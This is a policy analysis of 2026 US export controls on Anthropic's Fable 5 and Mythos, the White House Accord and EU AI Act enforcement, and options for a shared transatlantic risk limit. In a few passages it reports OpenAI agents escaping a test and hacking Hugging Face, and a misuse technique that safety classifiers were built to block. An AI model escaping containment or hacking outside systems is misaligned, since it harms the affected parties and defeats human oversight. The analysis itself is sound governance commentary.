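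The same day, OpenAI restricted a model without being ordered to, having just seen what could happen to a company that released first and negotiated afterwards. At the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

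Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear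 which changes had satisfied officials.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in a commentary on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Lutnick's letter cited this risk and named China and Russia, according to a Reuters report by Freifeld.

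Mayer Brown thinks the risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but considers the use of the law unprecedented. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. A January 2025 rule covered only model weights, and the Trump administration does not enforce it.

Commerce also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since. Congress is considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think the department lacks that power now.

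The order's reach is the hardest part to defend. The regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner, so a Canadian paralegal needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to annul the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Because Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, the courts may never settle the question.

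In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office, four House members also questioned whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, the Republican whose federal AI framework OpenAI later backed.

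### What risk did Washington act on?

Anthropic published its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the day of the order. According to the statement, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them too.

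Anthropic later examined Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. In the most serious example, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could do the same, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

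This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, but Commerce has not published an analysis that contradicts it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites one press report suggesting that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That would make the order look far more proportionate, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

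Politics is another possible explanation. Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon for months over limits on military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. But hostility toward Anthropic would not explain why the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so officials probably had a real security concern, even if politics also influenced them.

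Hoefer distinguishes two tests for when to control a model. An incremental-risk test is based on how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. A capability test depends only on whether the model can do something dangerous. If Anthropic's account is right, the order fails the first test, because blocking Fable 5 would deny an attacker almost nothing. It might pass the second, but so would an order against many competing models. Anthropic objected on this ground, writing that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

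Hoefer thinks the capability test has more merit than its critics admit, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. That may happen before officials can prove that a model is uniquely dangerous. This is a strong argument for controlling weights that anyone can download. It is weaker for a model that people use through Anthropic's servers, since Anthropic was able to cut off access within hours.

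The end of the episode better indicates how much risk officials would tolerate. They let Fable 5 return to the public even though its new classifier did not always block even the reported technique. Anthropic had also told them that perfect resistance to such techniques is probably impossible and that someone will eventually find a much broader one. The administration therefore accepted some risk of misuse. But the 99% figure is Anthropic's, and no official is known to have adopted it as a standard.

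Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a weakness by:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much work an attacker would need to use it
- how easily someone could find it

The scale's first criterion is Hoefer's incremental test. If Anthropic's results are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on it, and a government using the scale would have had little reason to act. The scale is only a proposal from companies that would benefit from fewer interventions. But as Anthropic points out in a later post, developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious such a weakness is.

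The administration seems to have responded less forcefully to loss of control than to misuse. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The senators' letter of 3 August discusses this incident and the June restrictions, but mentions no order against OpenAI in response. The administration had imposed a licence requirement within days of a model's release because of a possible attack by foreigners, but apparently did not do so after this attack by an American company's agents. This is partly because export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and an escaped agent is not an export in any ordinary sense.

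The June order is still hard to reconcile with the administration's rhetoric. In February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, criticised a focus on "speculative risks". On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reports.

### Why Anthropic and others objected

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order met none of these conditions. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the administration to lift the controls and commit to a new way of assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Defenders had reason to object because they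 use the restricted models to find flaws before attackers do.

The senators were more worried about China. They argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will be available next month will make other plans, perhaps by adopting a cheap Chinese model. They noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order. The rise could have had other causes, but the basic point is sound, because a hospital or a bank can hardly build an important system on a model that could suddenly become unavailable.

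### How long did Europe wait for Mythos?

The EU was trying to get access to Mythos well before Washington restricted it. Anthropic announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April and gave about 50 organisations access. The UK's AI Security Institute soon published the results of a test of it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's had begun talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

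The date of the Commission's first request is unclear. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from a French website for digital professionals, reports five months of negotiations up to September, which would put the start in April. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, after EU officials met its executives in San Francisco. A Lithuanian report, Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, says the talks before this offer lasted only several weeks, so they may have begun a little later than BDM suggests.

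The offer left open the awkward question of how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems when ENISA used Mythos, according to Diena.lt. The two sides argued for months about the type and scope of access, and the US order then complicated the talks, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it.

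By BDM's count, about two of the five months had passed before Lutnick sent his letter. The controls lasted 18 days, and roughly ten more weeks passed after he lifted them. Washington may also be responsible for some of those ten weeks, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on 30 June over access for its international partners. Business Standard describes foreign institutions' access as "in limbo" even after the restrictions eased.

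The US order probably lengthened the delay but did not start it. AFP's report in The New Indian Express that testing took months "following US export control orders" overstates the order's role. The UK's early test shows that a foreign government body could get access in April, so the EU's slow start must have had other causes, such as Anthropic's choice of partners or the Commission's lack of preparation.

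ENISA's access also excludes the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK institute reportedly lacks that version too, so Anthropic does not seem to have singled out the EU. BDM reports that ENISA is testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well.

A future US order could interfere directly with the AI Act. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it. If the June controls had still applied, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let European officials use Fable 5. Without one, it would have had to break American law or risk a fine for refusing the AI Office. The controls had ended by August, but Lutnick can reimpose them, and an EU official admitted to AFP that problems with access could recur.

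Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies around the world.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned in Brussels on 30 November that dependence on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak. She also admitted that Europe might be behind in building frontier models. Her special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan that aims, among other things, to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. More computing power would help European developers train frontier models, but it would not give ENISA access to an American model that Washington had restricted.

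### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement of a single page. Each company promised four layers of checks:

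- controls on its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, including measures to stop models hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them as well
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

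The Accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage of the Accord that leaves open a later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps".

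Officials and the companies set several deadlines in a White House statement on 3 December, reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by that date, a looser promise than the others.

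The Accord is stricter than the EU's Code of Practice in that it calls for an auditor to check whether a company's whole system of controls works. The Code normally requires outsiders to evaluate a model, but it has no general requirement for this kind of audit. Meta, which refused to sign any of the Code, has now agreed to be audited this way. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a significant positive step".

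The Accord was also much easier to sign than the Code. Each company hires its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common testing method. The auditor reports to the company's board, whereas signatories of the Code must report to the AI Office. The Accord requires companies to fix problems, but not to define an unacceptable level of risk or to stop when they reach it. A company could meet every milestone with an undemanding auditor and low internal standards, and the public might never find out.

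The six companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could make the Accord more demanding. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Trump rejected new guardrails two weeks before he signed the Accord, so a binding version seems unlikely unless he changes his mind again.

### How do the two systems decide?

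The US has used export controls and voluntary measures in quite different ways, so the table separates them.

| Question | US export controls, June 2026 | US executive order and Accord | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary | The NSA director on which models are covered; companies on their own controls | The developer first, then the Commission |
| By what standard? | "Unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | A classified cyber threshold; each company's internal standards | The developer's own limits on risk, which it must justify to the AI Office |
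| How openly? | Unpublished letters to one company | Public texts, secret tests, no promise to publish audits | Public rules, mostly confidential cases |
| What can a company do about a decision? | Negotiate or sue; no published appeal procedure | Decline to take part; the executive order gives it no enforceable rights | See the Commission's findings and reply before a fine, then go to court |

The senators asked the administration to publish its standards, name the responsible officials, and let companies present technical evidence and appeal. The AI Act already provides most of this. Its standards for acceptable risk are vague, but a company at least knows which articles it must obey and which institution will judge it.

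The EU's advantage in openness is smaller than its published rules suggest, since the August requests and the companies' answers remain confidential. Its safeguards for companies are also untested, because the Commission has not yet taken a decision against a frontier developer under the Act.

Washington moved much faster than Brussels. Commerce acted three days after the release of Fable 5, while the Commission mainly asked questions during its first four months with enforcement powers. Speed could matter a lot if a model really were helping people attack hospitals or power grids. Officials could act quickly and still be required to explain their decision to the company soon afterwards. The senators wanted roughly this when they asked for standards for emergency action.

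The US action also had a wider effect than the EU's powers would allow. Lutnick's letter formally restricted only foreigners, but it left hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, without Fable 5. If the Commission restricted a model, Americans could still use it.

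## Could the US and the EU fix a common risk level?

The US and the EU will almost certainly not agree on an enforceable numerical limit on risk while Trump is president. They would struggle under any president, because nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce a limit. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities are more realistic, since companies and official institutes on both sides of the Atlantic already run similar ones. Europeans have reason to want some agreement, because a developer that leaves the EU market largely escapes the AI Act but can still cause harm in Europe.

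To fix a common risk level, negotiators would have to agree on which harms count, how to measure the risk, where to set the limit, who verifies compliance and what happens after a breach. The current dispute hinders agreement on the last two far more than on the others.

### How much do the two sides already share?

The US and the EU mostly agree on which harms matter. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons appear in both the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord. EFE's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, put cybersecurity first when she described the safety rules she wanted the world to agree on, and spoke of keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists. American officials would be very unlikely to object to those aims.

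Loss of control would be harder to agree on, because Trump calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. But the Accord covers measures to stop models hacking other systems, and the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 were mostly of this kind. Negotiators could set a limit on agents hacking computers without permission, and the text would not need to mention a takeover. They would probably have to leave out large-scale manipulation, the remaining risk specified in the Code, because it is close to political speech and the US government already objects to the EU's law on online content.

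Measurement is mainly a scientific problem. Nobody can observe a yearly risk of one in a million. If a developer works for *n* years without a catastrophe, its record shows with 95% confidence only that its yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. The developer would need about three million years without a catastrophe to show that it met the limit. Five equally safe developers could pool their records and show this in 600,000 years.

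Any such figure therefore has to be calculated by multiplying four estimates: the chance that a model can help with an attack, that someone capable tries to use it, that the safeguards fail, and that the attack works. If one expert's estimate is three times another's at each step, their final figures will differ by a factor of 81.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, put the objection more bluntly, calling figures such as a 10% chance of extinction a "gut vibe check" that people present as a concrete measurement (quoted in CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). He is right that the precision is false. Nuclear regulators also work with estimates for accidents too rare to observe, but they know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how frontier models fail.

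The US and the EU could more easily agree on tests of what a model can do than on a common risk level. A test might show that a model completes a simulated attack on a company's network in six out of ten attempts. A European and an American laboratory could both run that test and get roughly the same result, though it would not show how likely a real catastrophe is.

Neither side has set its own risk limit. The Code lets developers set their own acceptance criteria, and the companies in the Accord write their own internal standards. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks that Brussels still lacks "clear red lines", and he sees no credible plan for a system that its developer cannot show to be under meaningful human control (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). The negotiators therefore have no conflicting limits to reconcile, but they also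 have no starting point. The Code's drafters could not keep a common scale for companies' risk tiers, even though they were writing for only one regulator.

Trade politics begins to matter in deciding who verifies. Both systems accept outside checks in principle, and one qualified firm could perhaps be both a company's auditor under the Accord and its evaluator under the Code. But its findings would go to the company's board under the Accord and reach the AI Office under the Code, which revives the American complaint about trade secrets.

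Penalties are the most damaging part of the dispute. A large fine on an American developer is the most likely trigger for a new tariff threat, and the Accord has no penalties. The two governments would not need identical penalties. They could agree that a developer above the limit must fix the problem before releasing a model, and each could enforce this in its own market.

### Why separate limits do not suffice

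If EU law held each of five developers selling in Europe to a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000,000, their combined risk would be at most about 5 in 1,000,000. If one of them then left the EU market and worked to a limit of 1 in 10,000 instead, the combined risk could rise to about 104 in 1,000,000. These numbers are invented, since the EU has no such limit and nobody knows the real risks.

| Situation | Total yearly risk, per million |
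|---|---|
| All five developers work to 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 |
| One leaves and works to 1 in 10,000 | 104 |
| One leaves, and the other four eliminate their risk completely | 100 |
| All five accept a common limit of 1 in 100,000 | 50 |

The departure makes the total about 21 times higher. If the risk then stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 1%, compared with about 0.05% without the departure. Europeans would still bear this risk, but their regulator would have lost most of its power over the company responsible for nearly all of it. Stricter rules for the companies that stayed would hardly help, as the third row shows.

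These sums assume that the developers' risks are independent, but this matters little because the developer that left largely determines the total after its departure either way. If all the models shared the same hidden flaw, so that the catastrophes always happened together, the total would be 1 in a million before the departure and 100 in a million afterwards.

The assumption that harm crosses borders matters more. It is reasonable for a pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack, but much less so for an attack on one country's power grid. If only a tenth of the departed developer's catastrophes reached Europe, Europeans would face a risk of 14 in a million, still nearly three times as high as before.

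The example also assumes that the company becomes 100 times more dangerous after it leaves, which is the easiest assumption to attack. Customers, insurers, American state laws and its own staff would all restrain it. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026 for safety reasons that had little to do with Europe. But even a much smaller increase would matter. If the company worked to a risk level of 6 in a million, the total would double.

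The best argument for compromise is in the last row of the table, which shows that Europeans would be safer under a common limit ten times looser than the EU's own than under the EU's limit with one company outside it. This also gives a developer some bargaining power, because it can threaten to leave whenever it finds a rule too demanding, and the EU has to guess whether the threat is serious.

A limit on each developer's risk also does not cap the total risk. If 12 developers each worked to 1 in a million, the total would be 12 in a million, and every new entrant would add to it. A cap on the total would have to divide a fixed amount of risk among the companies, so each newcomer would shrink everyone else's share. This would presumably give established developers a reason to keep newcomers out.

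### Would companies follow Europe's rules everywhere?

A developer that stays in the EU may apply European rules to its whole business because running two systems is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", a term that also covers foreign governments copying EU law. If the effect is strong, the fifth developer in the example keeps to the risk level of 1 in 1,000,000 everywhere, and Americans benefit from the European rule without the US having to pass its own.

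In August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone, Chatham House expected the Code to have a global impact, but added that people hotly debate how much of the EU's approach to AI other countries will copy. It also noted that companies had protested and then mostly signed, which suggested that they would mostly try to comply. The signatures show that companies were willing to accept the Code's terms, but they are weaker evidence of what companies would do after an expensive decision against them.

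The Brussels effect fits the security of frontier model weights quite well, because a developer will rarely train a separate model for Europe. A developer that protects its weights well enough for the AI Office has therefore protected them for everyone. Safeguards that developers can vary by region won't necessarily spread this way.

The effect also depends on how much a company earns in Europe. OpenAI would lose a great deal by leaving, while a Chinese developer with a tiny share of European chatbot use would lose almost nothing. Any developer could also sell its safer models in Europe and keep its most dangerous one for internal use or sale at home. The AI Act gives the EU little or no power over such a model, which might be the one Europeans should worry about most.

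Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics in the European Parliament have noted that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe. This is a weak objection by itself, because the Brussels effect works through sales rather than office location, but it is a good one where a developer has no European sales to lose.

The California and New York laws resemble the EU's rules. This may be some evidence of the other kind of Brussels effect, in which governments elsewhere copy EU laws, but legislators on both sides of the Atlantic could instead have started from the companies' own frameworks.

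Even a strong Brussels effect would not produce a common risk limit at present, because the Code does not set one. A company that applies its safety framework worldwide spreads the EU's procedure and a limit that the company chose itself.

### What have governments proposed?

At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe and the US should work together on AI, citing their complementary strengths and common security interests, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. Her reported remarks include no proposal for how to do this.

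In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen announced joint work on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security, and named Canada and the UK as partners. She did not name the US government, but she wanted to invite the leading laboratories, most of them American, to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she gave no date for this meeting. The summary of her plans in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) doesn't include one either.

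Virkkunen had told journalists the day before that a global deal to slow AI was not very realistic, because somebody will always be willing to speed it up. EFE reports that she preferred to seek agreement on common safety rules. Her position is compatible with von der Leyen's if von der Leyen wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and was not proposing a treaty. Soares and Jahangir report that Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing the rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive "copied almost wholesale".

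#### The Finnish–Norwegian initiative

The most ambitious text came from the leaders of Finland and Norway on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

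Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the statement at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the US, China, Britain and France were not among them. Most of the world's leading developers are in those four countries. The same report says the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, which a common risk level would have to include.

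Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also wants a body like the IAEA. The comparison makes AI verification look somewhat easier than it is, because inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original where it was. Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because they are large, expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors might be able to check how much computing power a company used, but they would need access to the model to find out what it can do.

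#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed something closer to the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, seems to want more. In Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he said the proposed board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. That would require technical staff and access to models, which the Financial Stability Board has never needed because it does not inspect individual banks.

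Recommendations would be much easier for Washington to accept, since a government can ignore them. A board that only made recommendations could still publish a suggested limit and report which countries applied it. On 3 December, Solomon called the need for the board urgent but would not confirm that it was going ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The open letter that Uuk summarises asks EU leaders to back the board.

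The EU renewed its own push for a global pact in November. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI that month in Dublin, where Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral contributed. The Brussels Times reports that the leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

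### American resistance and the talks with China

The day after the Finnish–Norwegian call launched, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). He objected to international control of any kind, so a better-drafted proposal would not have satisfied him.

The US has rejected a much weaker text than an agreement on a common risk level. The final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 did little more than acknowledge a need for cooperation on AI governance. More than 60 countries, including China, signed it, but the US and Britain refused, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025). The US did endorse the Delhi declaration a year later, so it does not reject every such statement.

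Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, has been more accommodating. Calea Europeană reports that in September he promised to argue for EU cooperation with the US on AI, but also said that Washington would not let anyone regulate American platforms and companies so heavily that the US could not beat China. By that test, Washington could accept a common level if it placed little burden on American developers or also bound Chinese ones.

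Europe cannot deliver the second condition, but Trump might. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold regular talks after Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping. They also planned a channel for AI incidents. Neither step sets a limit on risk, but both show that the administration will negotiate about AI directly with another government, even though it rejects a body with authority over governments.

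The EU is not a party to those talks. If the US and China ever agreed on a threshold, the EU would have to either adopt a number it had not helped to set or keep a different one for the same companies. European officials might dislike that choice, but a limit that bound both American and Chinese developers would probably protect Europeans better than one the EU and the US agreed on without China.

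### What did the midterm elections change?

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to the Republicans' 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The result gives Congress a reason to act, but it is a poor guide to what voters want, since someone angry about a data centre's water use may have no opinion on model evaluations.

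The new Democratic majority cannot legislate alone. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Congress also cannot negotiate an agreement with the EU, which is the president's job.

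It can still investigate without him. Committees can summon executives, demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and incoming chairs have promised to look at AI companies. Public hearings might also give European officials a sworn account of how OpenAI's agents escaped, which they could compare with the company's written answers.

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. It would override only state laws that are less strict. Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, which would make the bill harder to pass. If it became law, the US would have mandatory federal assessments for the EU to recognise, where it now has hardly any.

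Some Republicans are also interested in AI safety. A new House caucus on the subject has more than two dozen members, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. It plans to help write bills and advise Congress after AI incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, a power similar to one the Commission already has.

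The Financial Times reported that von der Leyen saw working with Congress as an opportunity to discuss global governance but said it would take time. US states may move sooner. The Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states. A state cannot conclude a treaty with the EU, but it can adopt the same test for a dangerous capability, and a large state's law would reach many of the same developers as the EU's rules.

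### Four routes to a common level

The US and the EU could try to set a limit by treaty, recognise each other's assessments, share technical tests and thresholds, or rely on companies to apply similar limits of their own. The table gives a judgment of how well each arrangement would withstand three kinds of shock. The last column covers an export order like the one in June 2026 that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models.

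| Route | New US tariff threat | Change of government | US export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | Could stop the talks; less harmful once the treaty is in force | A president could withdraw | Blocks foreign inspectors unless the treaty exempts them |
| Mutual recognition | Either side could suspend it | Depends on both sides keeping credible evaluators | Assessments inside the US can continue |
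| Shared tests and thresholds | Little to retaliate against | Published tests stay usable | Tests survive, but Europeans may lose access to models |
| Company frameworks | Little direct effect | Companies may relax when pressure fades | Frameworks remain, but the order overrides any release plan |

A treaty is the only route that would oblige both governments to enforce the same limit. It would also make American retaliation harder to defend, because the US could not easily call a fine discriminatory after agreeing to the rule. But a treaty needs a willing president and two-thirds of the Senate, and a president could still withdraw after ratification, as Trump did in 2019 from a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. A treaty on frontier risk is unlikely before Trump's term ends in 2029, and negotiators would still need a way to measure the risk.

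Mutual recognition would require less agreement than a common risk level. An American evaluator would test a model in California, and the AI Office would accept the report as evidence under Article 55 without repeating the tests. The EU and the US already do something similar for medicines, where each generally relies on the other's inspections of drug factories. Companies would save time and reveal their secrets to fewer officials, which would address two of their stronger complaints about the EU.

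Only the EU would give something up in this bargain, because the US has no general federal assessment to waive in return. The EU would also have to trust reports on models its own staff might never have seen. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, warned after von der Leyen's speech that expertise in frontier AI compounds, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. If the AI Office relied on American reports for several years, it might lose the ability to judge their quality.

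Shared tests need the least political agreement. Suppose European, American and British evaluators agreed that a model needs much stronger safeguards if it can take over a simulated hospital network in half its attempts. A developer could write this threshold into its framework under the Code, and an American auditor could use it under the Accord. Neither the US nor the EU would have to accept the other's authority. Chatham House recommended that the EU share what it learned from the Code through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the OECD, an economic organisation to which the US and most EU countries belong. Both bodies would be well suited to agreeing on such tests.

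Secrecy is an obstacle to a common risk level because the American cyber tests are classified. Classification makes the tests harder to game, but foreign regulators can't use them. Evaluators could publish the threshold and the general method and share the test problems only among official institutes. This arrangement would still fail if an export order stopped the Europeans from running the test on the model.

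Company frameworks already provide a loose common risk level, and the six companies in the Accord plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. If all of them adopted the same limit, it would apply in both the US and the EU without a treaty. Gomez says that a few Silicon Valley companies should not be "setting the bar", and he suspects them of wanting to keep others from catching up. Companies can also weaken their commitments later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

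A signatory will find it harder to abandon a limit it set for itself once it has to answer for that limit to the AI Office. The EU would then be enforcing a company's own promise, and Washington would have more trouble presenting this as a foreign rule. Trump might threaten tariffs anyway, since none of his complaints about fines has depended on that kind of distinction.

The most durable arrangement would combine the last two routes. Official institutes would agree on the tests, companies would adopt the thresholds, and the EU and American states would enforce them separately. This would survive a tariff threat or a new president better than a treaty, because no single decision could undo all of it. But it would not cover a company that declined to take part and had no European business to protect, such as the one responsible for 100 of the 104 in the numerical example.

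### The case against any common level

The US and the EU could agree on a risk level that is too strict, which would delay useful models without making anyone much safer, or one that is too loose, which developers could cite when asked to do more. A common limit is also harder to correct than one set by either side alone, because both must agree on each change. The EU has not changed its own compute threshold as frontier models have advanced, even though the Commission can amend it without US agreement.

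A review date would help, as would a rule that the limit lapses unless both sides renew it. But either would give a hostile government an easy opportunity to let the agreement end. Shared tests carry less of this risk because evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy without renegotiating the rest.

Separate rules also let governments learn from one another. New York and the Code, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and after a few years officials may be able to tell which deadline produced better reports. This is a good argument for letting reporting deadlines and paperwork differ. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because governments would have to wait to see which jurisdiction's developer caused a disaster, and the victims would include people in the other jurisdiction.

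The European Council on Foreign Relations argues that the real problem in the global AI market is a lack of common rules, not excessive regulation. Differing rules do cost companies money, and a common minimum would reduce that cost without ending competition between regulators, because the EU or California could still require more. But a developer could then leave the stricter market and meet only the minimum, so the minimum would have to be acceptable on its own.

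The objection about consent is harder to answer. If the US and the EU fixed a common risk level, they would be deciding how much danger people in Kenya or Indonesia face from American models, and perhaps how soon those people can use the models, without giving either country a vote. The Finnish–Norwegian text acknowledges this problem by calling on governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed it. Michael Kratsios made a related argument in Delhi when he criticised the focus on speculative risks.

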